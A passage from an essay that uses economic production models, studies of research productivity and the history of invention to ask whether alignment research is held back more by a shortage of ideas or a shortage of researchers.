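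At that point neither input is a bottleneck, at least for someone with money to spend. There are still twice as many blocks of effort as batches of ideas, but only because ideas cost more. If a batch of ideas had cost $16 million, the original mix of one batch to four blocks would have been right.

If one input keeps giving a much higher return per dollar than the others, something must be stopping funders from buying more of it. They may have misjudged the returns, which is easy to do in research. Or money may not be able to buy the input quickly, as with a supervisor who has ten years' experience or an insight that nobody knows how to look for. A lasting single constraint is therefore most plausible for inputs that money can't buy quickly. It is less likely to be computing time or engineers, unless the whole market is short of them.

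The same reasoning applies to cheap AI labour. Suppose the price of effort falls to a ninth of its former level while the price of ideas stays the same. At σ = 0.5, a careful funder would use three times as much effort per idea, so the ratio of spending on effort to spending on ideas would fall to a third of what it was. At σ = 1, the funder would use nine times as much effort per idea and split the budget as before. At σ = 2, the funder would use 81 times as much effort per idea, and the spending ratio would rise ninefold. This is a version of what de La Grandville and Solow (2016), in *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth*, call the standard proposition about σ: the share of income that goes to the faster-growing input rises if σ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

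The argument is weaker when one payment buys both ideas and effort, as a researcher's salary does. In that case, we would learn very little about ideas from finding that salaries and computing have equal returns per dollar.

### The O-ring model

The CES function treats inputs as quantities, but many kinds of work depend on somebody doing each step properly. The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one type, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a production function around this kind of failure.

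Each step has a quality *q* between 0 and 1, the share of the product's full value that survives the step on average. A *q* of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Leaving out machinery, the expected value of the product is proportional to

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

A research project might have five steps: choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, analysing the results and checking them. If every step has a quality of 0.9, the project keeps 59% of its potential value. If the choice of question has a quality of 0.3 instead, that drops to 20%. Raising the weak step from 0.3 to 0.4 would then increase the project's value by a third, while raising one of the others from 0.9 to 1 would increase it by a ninth.

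Every step still has a positive marginal product, even though this looks like a bottleneck. Because the qualities are multiplied together, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between any two steps is 1, and a 1% improvement in any step raises the value by 1%. The weak step limits the project for two other reasons. Quality can't go above 1, so the project would keep only 30% of its potential value even if the other four steps were perfect. Kremer also assumes that quantity can't make up for quality within a project, just as a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

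The steps are also q-complements, meaning that improving one raises the value of improving the other. This affects who should work with whom. Suppose a group has two ideas, with qualities of 0.9 and 0.5, and two experimenters with the same qualities, and that each pair's output is the product of its qualities. Giving the better idea to the better experimenter yields a total of 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, while giving it to the worse one yields 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. Kremer uses the same logic to explain why firms tend to match workers of similar skill. In a research field, the value of a good idea therefore depends a lot on who takes it up.

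Whether research fits the model depends mainly on whether people can try again. If a step succeeds 30% of the time, three independent attempts will include at least one success 66% of the time. That would more than double the value of the project above, so extra effort would make up for low quality after all. But this only works if someone can tell which attempt succeeded, which is easy for code that either runs or crashes but may take years for the choice of a research question.

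Kremer also considers work done in stages, where people can spot a faulty item before passing it on. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. In this kind of work, the most skilled workers belong at the end, because a mistake there ruins more valuable work. Research may instead need them at the start when a badly chosen question comes to light only at the end, because all the work that followed the choice is wasted.

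### Ideas that need many things to go right

Benzell and Brynjolfsson (2021), in *The Innovation-Complexity Trade-off*, apply a similar model to new ideas. They start from the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that ideas can't stay scarce, because new ones are combinations of old ones. Ten concepts can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so the possibilities soon outnumber what anybody can develop. Benzell and Brynjolfsson add that each element of a new idea can be a bottleneck, since the idea works only as well as its worst-implemented element.

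In their model, the quality of each element is a random number between 0 and 1, and the quality of the whole is the idea's potential multiplied by the lowest of these numbers. The lowest number averages a half with one element, a fifth with four and a tenth with nine. A more complex idea is therefore worth attempting only if its potential is high enough to make up for the extra ways it can fail. These can grow faster than the number of parts. If a watchmaker has to adjust every part and also align every pair of parts, a watch with 10 parts has 55 points of failure and one with 20 parts has 210.

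One remedy they discuss is dividing the work into modules, so that people can get each part right without worrying about the rest. If the modules don't interact, the watch with 20 parts has only 20 points of failure. Another remedy is a simpler design. They compare a propeller engine with 196 labelled parts and 600 horsepower to Frank Whittle's jet engine of 1940, which had about 50 parts and produced 2,187 horsepower. They call such changes Copernican revolutions. An insight in alignment research could likewise make several difficult steps unnecessary, so an agenda that seems short of careful experimenters might instead need a better idea.

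Even if each project is limited by only one input, the field as a whole can gain from more of either. Suppose each project has an idea and a set-up for testing it, both of random quality, and is only as good as the worse of the two. The idea is the worse one in about half of the projects, so slightly better ideas everywhere would improve those projects, and slightly better set-ups would improve the rest. Average progress then behaves much as it does in the CES function with σ above 0.

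Separate projects may not depend on each other the way the steps of one project do. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a paper on why some countries are so much richer than others, combines production chains in which a problem at any point does a lot of damage with final products that easily replace each other. The best producers then matter disproportionately. Rival approaches to one alignment problem are perhaps like those final products. Each approach needs all its steps to go right, but if one approach works, it hardly matters that the others failed.

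Automation can also change which task is weakest. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest. Suppose a researcher spends 10 hours on each of three tasks, and the quality of a task is the number of hours spent on it divided by 20. Each task has a quality of 0.5, so the result has a quality of 0.125. If an AI system takes over one task at the same quality, the researcher can spend 15 hours on each of the other two and raise their quality to 0.75. The quality of the result rises to 0.28, more than twice as high, although the AI system is no better at its task than the researcher was. The number of tasks that AI can do would therefore be a poor guide to how much it speeds up research.

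### When the smooth model behaves like a bottleneck

People who believe in bottlenecks can reasonably reply that a marginal product can be positive and still too small to matter. If σ is low and one input is much scarcer than the other, the CES function has almost the same practical implications as strict complements.

The table shows the gain from doubling each input, with equal weights as before.

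| σ | One block of effort per batch of ideas | Four blocks per batch | Twenty blocks per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | effort 40%, ideas 40% | effort 37%, ideas 44% | effort 33%, ideas 49% |
| 0.5 | effort 33%, ideas 33% | effort 11%, ideas 67% | effort 2%, ideas 91% |
| 0.25 | effort 21%, ideas 21% | effort 0.5%, ideas 93% | effort under 0.01%, ideas nearly 100% |

At σ = 0.25 and four blocks per batch, doubling the workforce would add half a per cent to progress, so it is reasonable to call ideas the bottleneck. But this requires both a low σ and an imbalance between the inputs. When the inputs are balanced, neither is the bottleneck even if σ is very low. At σ = 0.9, both inputs matter a lot even when there is twenty times as much of one as of the other.

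Several economists argue that, in the economy as a whole, more of one input can't easily make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the production of both goods and ideas as a set of tasks with σ below 1. Total output then stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts. For example, software is about 2% of the American economy, so in a model of this type infinite software would make the country only about 2% richer. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, likewise find that productivity is especially sensitive to tasks with few people working on them.

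Jones (2026) applies the point to research in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test, so growth won't speed up much until AI can do the great majority of the slow tasks. The example fits alignment research less well than it might have a few years ago, because the agents that Wen and colleagues ran turned vague directions into their own methods. Any task that AI still does badly could hold research back in the same way, though choosing a hypothesis might no longer be one of them.

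The reply must also fit how funders spend their money. At σ = 0.25, a careful funder would choose four blocks of effort per batch of ideas only if a batch cost 256 times as much as a block. Ideas would then take up about 98% of the budget. So if ideas are close to being the single constraint and money can buy them, a well-run field should spend nearly all its money on getting more of them. A field that spends most of its money on carrying out ideas it already has is either making a mistake, unable to buy the ideas it needs, or not limited mainly by ideas.

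## The rival claims that ideas are scarce and that researchers are scarce

People who think ideas are the scarce input often add that money can't buy them. People who think researchers are scarce believe that ideas are easy to produce and that most go untried because nobody has the time. Economists have built models of both positions, and alignment researchers have argued for both.

### Ideas that arrive at random

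*Scarcity of Ideas and Optimal R&D Policy* (Basov, Erkal and colleagues, 2024) separates having an idea from carrying it out. In its model, society wants to solve one problem, and possible solutions occur to random people at random times. The arrival rate, λ, is the average number of ideas per year. It depends on how hard the problem is and how creative people are, and no reward can raise it.

Each idea has a cost, which only the person who thought of it knows. That person can pay the cost, solve the problem and collect a reward *p* from a planner such as a government, or can drop the idea, which then disappears. People therefore carry out an idea only if it costs no more than the reward. If *F*(*p*) is the share of ideas that cost *p* or less, solutions arrive at the rate

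λ × *F*(*p*).

The planner can't change λ, but can raise *F*(*p*) by offering more. The drawback of a high reward is that it pays for expensive ideas when a cheaper one might have come along soon. People with an expensive idea have no reason of their own to hold back, since the next idea will almost certainly occur to somebody else. The best reward is the cost at which solving the problem now is worth exactly as much as waiting. If a solution is worth *B* and the yearly discount rate is *r*, this is the *p* for which

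*B* − *p* = (λ/*r*) × (the area under *F* up to *p*).

The left side is the net benefit of carrying out an idea that costs *p*, and the right side is the value of waiting for a cheaper one.

Suppose a solution is worth $100 million, any cost from zero to $200 million is equally likely, and the discount rate is 5%.

| How often ideas arrive | Best reward | Share of ideas that people carry out | Average wait for a solution |
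|---|---|---|---|
| Four a year | $20 million | 10% | 2.5 years |
| One every 2.5 years | $50 million | 25% | 10 years |
| One every 16 years | $80 million | 40% | 40 years |

A planner who gets four ideas a year can reasonably pass up 90% of them. If an idea comes only once every 16 years, it makes sense to offer four times as much to carry it out. Someone who thinks good alignment ideas are rare should likewise be willing to spend more on carrying out each one.

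A larger reward can therefore still bring a solution sooner in a model built on scarce ideas. In the last row, a reward of $200 million would cover every idea and cut the average wait from 40 years to 16, but the solution is worth only $100 million. Ideas become the single binding constraint only once the reward covers all of them.

In practice, the planner doesn't know the arrival rate and can't see the ideas that people drop. The only evidence is how long the reward has gone unclaimed. Suppose the planner initially thinks that four ideas a year and one every 16 years are equally likely, and offers $20 million. If nobody has claimed it after five years, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 12%. Ideas now look scarcer, so waiting looks less attractive and the best reward goes up. Basov and colleagues prove that it keeps rising towards the full value of the solution until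 somebody succeeds. Similarly, under American patent law, evidence that people in a field have long recognised a problem without solving it helps to show that a solution wasn't obvious.

Basov and colleagues also apply this to laboratories. They conclude that if qualified researchers have tried for a long time to solve a problem and failed, the limit is ideas rather than facilities. But failure is much stronger evidence when the reward was generous. If the reward in the example were $50 million, five years without a solution would cut the probability of the higher rate to under 1%. Slow progress on a problem that few people have had the money to work on is only weak evidence that ideas are scarce.

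The model also assumes that ideas arrive at the same rate however many people are looking for them, an assumption that many people in the alignment dispute would want proved. Basov and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption in future work. They do allow that a planner may be unsure of the rate because they don't know how expert the potential inventors are, so different people might have ideas at different rates.

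### Researchers who don't stack

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, argues that adding talented people to alignment research does little to speed it up. If researchers "stacked", a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. Soares doesn't see this among the people who set research directions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy have each pursued their own direction, and he thinks none of them speeds up the others' work much. Collaborators and support staff might help one such person work twice as fast.

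Soares argues that the range of possible approaches is enormous and that few people have an intuition that can guide them towards a solution. A newcomer who does have one will probably pursue a new approach. Soares has tried several ways to get people who can lead research to work on the same approach, without success. In a deliberately crude example, every approach would succeed after 30 years of study, so the solution arrives 30 years after the first person started, however many others join.

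A related argument concerns work that has to happen in sequence. Suppose solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years and can't go any faster. The whole job then takes 25 years whether 184 people work on it or 10,000. More researchers or more directions to try wouldn't help, because the binding constraint is calendar time.

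Soares expects theoretical work, such as finding the right concepts for thinking about minds, to be mostly sequential. In mathematics and physics, a field has often had to train a new generation on half-right concepts before anyone could see what was wrong with those concepts. Observing how current AI systems behave is easier to divide among many people.

Even if researchers can't finish an approach sooner by working on it together, adding more of them could be very valuable. Soares concedes that some approaches take longer than others, so more people should shorten the wait at least a little. How much time they save depends on how much the approaches vary in length. If each researcher tries a different approach, and each approach is equally likely to take any time from 10 to 50 years, one researcher needs 30 years on average, the fastest of four needs 18, and the fastest of nine needs 14.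 Going from one researcher to four therefore saves 12 years on average, though it doesn't cut the time to a quarter.

The case for having more researchers is stronger if most approaches fail altogether. If each approach has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65%. Researchers whose work has little in common are especially useful because they are less likely to fail for the same reason.

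Soares's 25 years are also years of thinking by humans. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of AI agents working in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Running agents in parallel wouldn't shorten work that has to happen in sequence, but that work would take less time if the agents could do conceptual work faster than people.

### Work under the streetlight

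Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* is about which problems researchers choose. It begins with an old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers choose problems the same way.

Alice is the counterpart to Bob, the newcomer who works on debate. She spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check for themselves. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves into AI governance. Bob has results to show, so he stays, and funders keep paying him. Over time, the field fills up with people who work on easy problems, whether or not those are the ones that matter.

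Companies can select theories in the same way. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company consulting two safety thinkers. One thinker's theory implies that racing to build advanced AI is incompatible with safety. The other's could, on a generous reading, allow racing, and the company adopts that one.

Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. Another newcomer, Carol, notices that tampering with sensors could hide a problem from the people who rely on them. She briefly wonders whether there is a solution that doesn't need accurate sensors, but she can't see where to begin, so she turns back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies this, perhaps by saying that a simplified version is a useful step or that near-term AI systems will solve the hard part.

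Wentworth's remedy is to recruit different people. Some researchers see ways into the hard problems, and Wentworth thinks this takes roughly the skill of a physicist with a recent doctorate. The field instead draws heavily on student groups made up mostly of fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. Wentworth would bring in physicists and have them form a largely separate community.

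Wentworth's position is therefore partly a claim that an unusual kind of researcher is scarce. In the terms of Basov and colleagues, the arrival rate of ideas depends on who is looking for them. A funder who agreed with Wentworth would still pay salaries, but to different people.

The story about Alice and Bob doesn't show that Bob's work is useless. As Wentworth acknowledges, the same selection would happen if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. The essay assumes that most researchers are looking in the wrong place and leaves the arguments for this to other posts. Carol's justifications could also be true even if she thought of them only after giving up.

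Wen and colleagues expect that a general solution to their supervision problem would help AI systems work on problems whose results nobody can easily score. If they are right, work with measurable results could lead to work on the hard problems. Wentworth's story is more persuasive as a warning about evidence, because researchers who were looking in the wrong place could still publish steadily.

### More combinations than anyone can test

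The economic case for scarce effort goes back to Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998). Benzell and Brynjolfsson start from its argument about combinations, which Weitzman modelled on how plant breeders cross existing varieties. He concludes that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate ideas than by our ability to turn a great many potential ideas into something usable. According to the essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, his example was Edison, who tested thousands of materials in his search for a light-bulb filament.

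Suppose a research team starts with 10 concepts, and every pair is a possible research direction. Testing a pair takes one researcher-month, and the team has 150 researcher-months a year. A fifth of the pairs work, and each success becomes a new concept that can combine with all the others.

| Year | Concepts at the start | Untested pairs | Pairs the team tests | New concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
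| 1 | 10 | 45 | 45 | 9 |
| 2 | 19 | 126 | 126 | 25 |
| 3 | 44 | 775 | 150 | 30 |
| 4 | 74 | 2,380 | 150 | 30 |
| 5 | 104 | 4,885 | 150 | 30 |

In the first two years, the team tests every pair and has time left over, so hiring would add nothing. From the third year on, there are more pairs than it can test, so adding pairs would make no difference, while doubling the staff would double the number of new concepts. The constraint moves from ideas to effort and stays there unless the team grows as fast as the number of pairs.

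In the essay's larger version, there are 100 initial ideas, a success rate of 1% and a cost of $1 million per test. After five rounds, there are 1.6 million new pairs to test, which the United States could pay for with less than a tenth of its annual output. One round later there are 153 million, and the country's entire output could pay for only 21 million tests a year.

This result depends on the success rate. If only one pair in a thousand worked, the 10 concepts in the small example would probably produce nothing new, and the team would run out of pairs in less than four months. The rate might also fall over time, since elaborate ideas could be harder to combine than simple ones. Weitzman considered such cases. Growth can stop if combining ideas gets steadily harder and ideas matter enough for progress.

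Researchers may also be better at choosing combinations than they are in the example. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that most useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind, and in a later model by Charles Jones, researchers can sort through all the combinations without any effort before they start work. The better researchers are at choosing, the less a long list of untested combinations matters.

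### The backlog in alignment research

Wen and colleagues wrote in 2026 that alignment has far more exciting directions than researchers, which is something like the situation in the later years of the table. They were mainly concerned that time spent on well-specified problems leaves researchers less time for vaguer and riskier bets, which need human judgement most. They want to hand the well-specified problems to AI agents so that people can work on the rest.

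Wen and colleagues agree with Wentworth that researchers spend too little time on problems that nobody yet knows how to specify. They attribute this to a shortage of hours, whereas Wentworth blames the choices of researchers and funders, and doubts that most people now in the field could make progress on the hard problems if they tried. If Wentworth is right, many of the researchers whom AI agents free from routine work will choose another easy problem.

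The diagnosis is a judgement by people inside the field, and an exciting direction may still be unlikely to work. Their own trial also suggests that directions still have some value at the margin, since nine agents made faster progress when each was assigned a different starting direction. Without assigned directions, the agents soon crowded into a few approaches. A field can therefore have a long list of directions and still benefit from someone spreading researchers across them. The trial also partly answers Soares, because the agents shared findings and code while working from different starting points. But they were all working towards the same numerical score, and researchers who disagree about what the problem is have no such score.

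### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

If ideas were running out, one might expect each researcher to achieve less. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020, found this almost everywhere they looked. They start from the equation

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

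These figures depend on an unusual definition of an idea, which Bloom and colleagues treat as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage. Suppose a constant number of researchers adds 1.5 tonnes a year to a farm's harvest. That is growth of 1.5% when the harvest is 100 tonnes, but only 1% when it reaches 150 tonnes. By this measure, research productivity has fallen by a third, although the farm still gains 1.5 tonnes a year. An OECD chapter uses a similar example to explain why some economists reject the conclusion. Bloom and colleagues remark that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?"

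More importantly, ideas in this sense are a product of research, while the dispute about bottlenecks concerns ideas as an input to it. The equation has no term for ideas that nobody has tried yet. It also implies that more researchers always bring more growth. If doubling the density of chips takes 18 times as many people, that is at least as good a reason to call researchers scarce as to call ideas scarce. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from an American think tank, points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the way to restore fast growth is to add even more researchers, perhaps in the form of AI systems.

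Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the finding itself. Using patents to measure ideas, they look separately at how well research spending produces ideas and how well ideas produce growth. In an example from the magazine Asterisk, researchers keep breeding better seeds but farmers don't buy them, so crop yields stagnate. Bloom and colleagues' method would show a fall in research productivity, even though the researchers are doing as well as ever.

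Fort and colleagues matched patents to American firms from 1977 to 2021 and found that patents per dollar of research spending rose. A firm that spent 10% more on research got about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8% more by the mid-2010s. A firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years also saw its sales per worker grow 1.2 points faster at the start of the period and 3.7 points faster by the end. But the growth that firms had in common, after allowing for their own patents, declined, possibly because firms now benefit less from each other's ideas.

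Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. As Fort and colleagues acknowledge, firms don't patent every idea, and the unpatented ones might matter more and be getting scarcer. The figures also don't prove that extra spending caused the extra patents. Firms can choose which problems to work on, so a steady flow of patents might partly come from moving to problems where patents are easier to get, as in a commercial version of Wentworth's streetlight.

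The closest measure of an insight in these data is a breakthrough patent, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Adjusted for research spending, the number of breakthroughs per firm rose and then fell steeply. Fort and colleagues suggest that truly innovative ideas come in bursts. That pattern fits the view that ideas arrive at random better than the total number of patents does.

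Both studies give evidence about what research effort yields. Neither counts untried ideas, so neither can show whether a field is short of ideas or of researchers. Fort and colleagues find that throughout the period, a firm that spends more tends to get more patents, but less than proportionally. Even at the later rate, a firm that doubled its spending would get only about 40% more patents. This counts against the idea that effort is usually worthless until there is a new insight. But the evidence comes from commercial research, and most firms can tell whether a product works much sooner than alignment researchers can tell whether a theory is right.

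### What remains of the dispute

Much of the disagreement comes from the two senses of "idea". Weitzman's untested pairs are directions, like the backlog that Wen and colleagues describe, and most of them may fail. Soares and Wentworth want insights. In the model of Basov and colleagues, every idea solves the problem if somebody pays for it, so their ideas correspond only to those of Weitzman's pairs that work.

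Suppose an alignment agenda has 1,000 untested directions, each of which takes six researcher-months to test. Its 20 researchers can finish 40 directions a year. Ten more researchers would finish another 20 a year, while a hundred more directions would not increase the number finished. For ordinary results, effort is the single constraint, as in Wen and colleagues' diagnosis.

Suppose the agenda's central problem also needs an insight, and that each finished direction has a 1 in 400 chance of producing it. The 20 researchers then have about a 10% chance of finding it in a given year, and adding ten more raises this to about 14%. If finished directions never produce the insight, the new researchers contribute nothing to the central problem, however many ordinary results they publish. Wentworth's diagnosis would then hold for the central problem but not for the rest of the agenda, where Wen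 and colleagues would still be right.

The two sides would still disagree about the 1 in 400 figure. In Weitzman's model, all new concepts come from testing combinations, so effort always has some chance of producing a useful idea. Basov and colleagues assume that effort does not affect when ideas arrive. Wentworth takes a position in between, in which the chance depends on who does the work and which problems they face. The two sides might also disagree about how much the ordinary results are worth if nobody ever solves the central problem.

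Soares's argument about sequential work also holds under this distinction. If only people who have spent years working with one insight can see the next, a field could have plenty of directions and talented researchers and still need years for each advance.

The distinction also makes a backlog harder to interpret, because a team that lacks an insight can look badly understaffed. In the third year of the example with 10 concepts, about 155 of the 775 untested pairs work, but the team doesn't know which, so its 150 researcher-months produce 30 new concepts. If an insight ruled out all the other pairs in advance, the same team could produce 150. Without the insight, that would take five times as many people.

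## The view that ideas and effort unlock each other in turn

Ideas and effort may take turns limiting research progress. An insight can open up questions that keep researchers busy for months or years, and their answers can then lead to the next insight. If so, two people who looked at the same field in different years could reach opposite conclusions about whether ideas or researchers were scarce, and both be right.

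### Imbalances that direct invention

Historians of technology have described a similar pattern in industry. In *The Direction of Technological Change*, Rosenberg (1969) asked why inventors work on one problem rather than another. Companies always want to cut costs, so that desire can't explain why a particular invention came when it did. Rosenberg argued that when a production process has many connected parts, improving one part makes the others lag behind, and the people who run the process will almost certainly notice. One invention therefore leads to the next in what Rosenberg called a compulsive sequence.

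A small example comes from the bicycle craze of the 1890s. Factories began to shape the outside of wheel hubs with a faster forming tool, but they still drilled out the inside with ordinary drills, which couldn't keep up. They got the full benefit of the forming tool only after they adopted a faster drill with a channel that carried oil to its cutting edge.

High-speed steel had larger effects. At the Paris Exposition of 1900, Frederick Taylor and his associates showed tools that could make heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from a previous maximum of about 20. Existing machines couldn't stand the strain, so manufacturers had to redesign their frames, gears and controls. Some of the improvements went well beyond what the new steel required, such as letting operators change a machine's speed just by moving a lever. Rosenberg concluded that a discovery can be much bigger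 than the problem that prompted it.

Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, calls a lagging part a "reverse salient", after the military term for a section of a front line that has fallen behind the rest. The main example is the ship's compass. Magnetic compasses worked well on wooden ships, but iron hulls and electric motors disturbed them, and as guns gained range, a small compass error caused a bigger miss. Elmer Sperry and other inventors concentrated on this problem, with money from an arms race, and by the eve of the First World War several of them had introduced gyrocompasses, which magnetic fields don't affect.

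If the state of a system largely determines what people invent next, several people should often invent the same thing at about the same time. Invention & Technology's *How Did The Heroic Inventors Do It?* gives an example. Engineers in the mid-1880s knew they needed a motor for alternating current, and Nikola Tesla and four other inventors in Germany, Sweden and the United States patented suitable motors and generators almost simultaneously.

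Inventors also watched each other. As a young man, Sperry followed the latest patents to find out where other professionals were working. He started with arc lighting, where American patents rose from 8 in 1878 to 62 in 1882. So inventors may crowd around a problem partly because it is popular, whether or not it is the one that limits the system.

The three-element vacuum tube, one of the founding inventions of electronics, had a less orderly history. In 1900, Lee De Forest saw a gas flame brighten when a nearby transmitter gave off sparks, and concluded that hot gas could detect radio waves. He soon found that the flame was only responding to the sound of the sparks, but he remained convinced that the effect existed and kept looking for it. His search led to the vacuum tube, which worked for a different reason.

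Compulsive sequences can also stop. Hughes thought that opportunities for invention disappear once all the parts of a system are in balance. Rosenberg mentioned armourers, who spent the sixteenth century trying to keep up with firearms and failed because armour that gave real protection was too heavy to wear. He also suggested that imbalances prompted fewer inventions in farming because the farmers who noticed the problems weren't trained to solve them. Many of these problems had to wait for specialists such as geneticists and soil chemists. Research could stall in a similar way if experimenters can see that a method fails but lack the mathematics to work out why.

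These examples support the view about research only indirectly. In a bicycle factory or a warship, the shortage moved from one part of the system to another, and removing it took both a new idea and the effort to develop it. This shows that a shortage can direct people towards an idea, but not that ideas and effort were scarce at different times.

### The textile sequence and its dates

The most famous compulsive sequence comes closer, because it begins with a shortage of labour. John Kay's flying shuttle made weaving faster. The Economic Historian's *A Myth of Machines* recounts that, as William Radcliffe wrote in 1828, each weaver then needed the yarn of five to eight spinners. Inventors responded with spinning machines, which produced so much yarn that weavers became scarce until Edmund Cartwright invented the power loom.

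| Date | Invention | Work it sped up |
|---|---|---|
| 1733 | Kay's flying shuttle (patent) | Weaving |
| mid-1760s | Hargreaves's spinning jenny (patent in 1770) | Spinning |
| 1769 | Arkwright's water frame (patent) | Spinning |
| 1775–79 | Crompton's spinning mule | Spinning |
| 1785 | Cartwright's power loom (patent) | Weaving |
| 1822 | Roberts's cast-iron power loom (patent) | Weaving |

The order of the inventions fits this view, but their timing is harder to reconcile with it. About 30 years passed between the flying shuttle and the jenny. Few manufacturers used Cartwright's loom, and it took decades of further work before power looms were clearly better than hand looms.

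O'Brien (2019), in *The Precocious Mechanization of a Global Industry*, rejects the story, arguing that Kay's shuttle spread too slowly and affected demand for yarn too little to explain spinning machines that appeared decades later. Cotton weavers in Lancashire hardly used the shuttle before the invention of the jenny, and it would have helped them less than it helped other weavers because most of their cloth was narrow. O'Brien also objects more generally that a story of challenge and response fits almost any series of inventions and never explains why some responses take much longer than others.

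Patent records don't support the story either. If shortages directed invention, textile patents should cluster around whichever stage of production was holding up the rest. O'Brien reports that they don't, and that the clusters that do appear are mostly improvements to existing prototypes. This counts against Rosenberg's version of turn-taking, but it fits the idea that an insight opens up many smaller problems for others to solve.

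Hargreaves may still have been responding to a shortage of spinners, though one with a more local cause. He worked as a weaver near Blackburn, where the main product was a plain cloth for printing, half cotton and half linen. From about 1750, manufacturers left it to the weavers to get the cotton spun. At the same time, the booming worsted industry in neighbouring Yorkshire offered local women other spinning work. Manufacturers of striped and checked cloth could save on expensive cotton by using more linen, but doing this with Blackburn's cloth would have made the printed patterns look speckled. Hargreaves's first jenny had eight spindles, and a weaver's children could work it at home.

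On this account, the invention came from a branch of the industry that needed its inputs in fixed proportions and so couldn't easily avoid the shortage. A research team may likewise put more thought into saving effort when it can't just switch to projects that need less of it. But this is only one case, and Rosenberg warned that historical examples prove nothing by themselves.

### Steady flows of ideas

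Ideas and effort can depend on each other without ever taking turns as the binding constraint. Suppose an agenda has *L* researchers, each of whom can test *c* ideas a month. Each test leads to *b* new ideas on average, where *b* is below 1, and people think of another *s* ideas a month without any test.

While there is a backlog of ideas, researchers test *cL* of them a month, and *s* + *bcL* new ones arrive. If more arrive than the researchers can test, the backlog keeps growing and effort is the limit. If fewer arrive, the backlog eventually runs out. From then on, researchers can test ideas only as fast as they arrive, so the number of tests *x* satisfies *x* = *s* + *bx*, which gives *x* = *s*/(1 − *b*). In the long run, therefore,

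tests per month = the smaller of *cL* and *s*/(1 − *b*).

For example, suppose each researcher tests one idea a month, *b* = 0.4 and *s* = 6, so the second term is 6/0.6 = 10. Eight researchers test 8 ideas a month while 9.2 new ones arrive, so they never run out and effort is always the limit. Twelve researchers use up any backlog and then settle at 10 tests a month, with ideas always the limit from then on.

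This is the formula for strict complements again, even though testing ideas produces more of them. A thirteenth researcher would add nothing in the long run, because there would be no ideas left to test. But one more unprompted idea a month would add about 1.7 tests a month, since testing it leads to 0.4 of another idea, which leads to 0.16 of another, and so on.

A delay between a test and the ideas it prompts doesn't keep the limit alternating between effort and ideas either. A burst of 10 extra ideas would lead to 4 more some months later, then 1.6, and the effect would soon die away. The limit can move from effort to ideas if more people join the agenda, but it won't move back unless some of them leave or ideas start to arrive faster.

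If *b*, the average number of new ideas each test produces, is greater than one, ideas never run out and effort is always the limit. In the earlier example where researchers combined concepts in pairs, *b* was about 12 in the third year. So people who see a growing backlog and people who see researchers without good ideas could both be describing stable situations, in agendas where tests produce ideas at different rates.

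### Insights that come in lumps

Ideas and effort take turns limiting progress when ideas arrive in large batches that depend on earlier results. Suppose an insight opens up 60 questions, a team can settle 10 a month, and the next insight comes 6 months after the last result. The team works for 6 months and waits for 6, so it produces 60 results a year, or 5 a month on average.

| Change | Months of work | Months of waiting | Results per month |
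|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Twice the staff | 3 | 6 | 6.7 |
| Half the wait | 6 | 3 | 6.7 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 10 |

By the strict definition, there is a single binding constraint in any given month. During the 6 months of work, another insight would only add to the pile of questions, and during the 6 months of waiting, more staff would have nothing to do. Over the decade, however, there is no single binding constraint, because adding staff and shortening the wait help equally.

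To see why, let *r* be the number of questions the team can settle in a month and *w* the wait in months. A full cycle lasts 60/*r* + *w* months and produces 60 results. If *q* = 60/*w* is the number of questions opened up per month of waiting, then

results per month = 60 / (60/*r* + *w*) = 1 / (1/*r* + 1/*q*).

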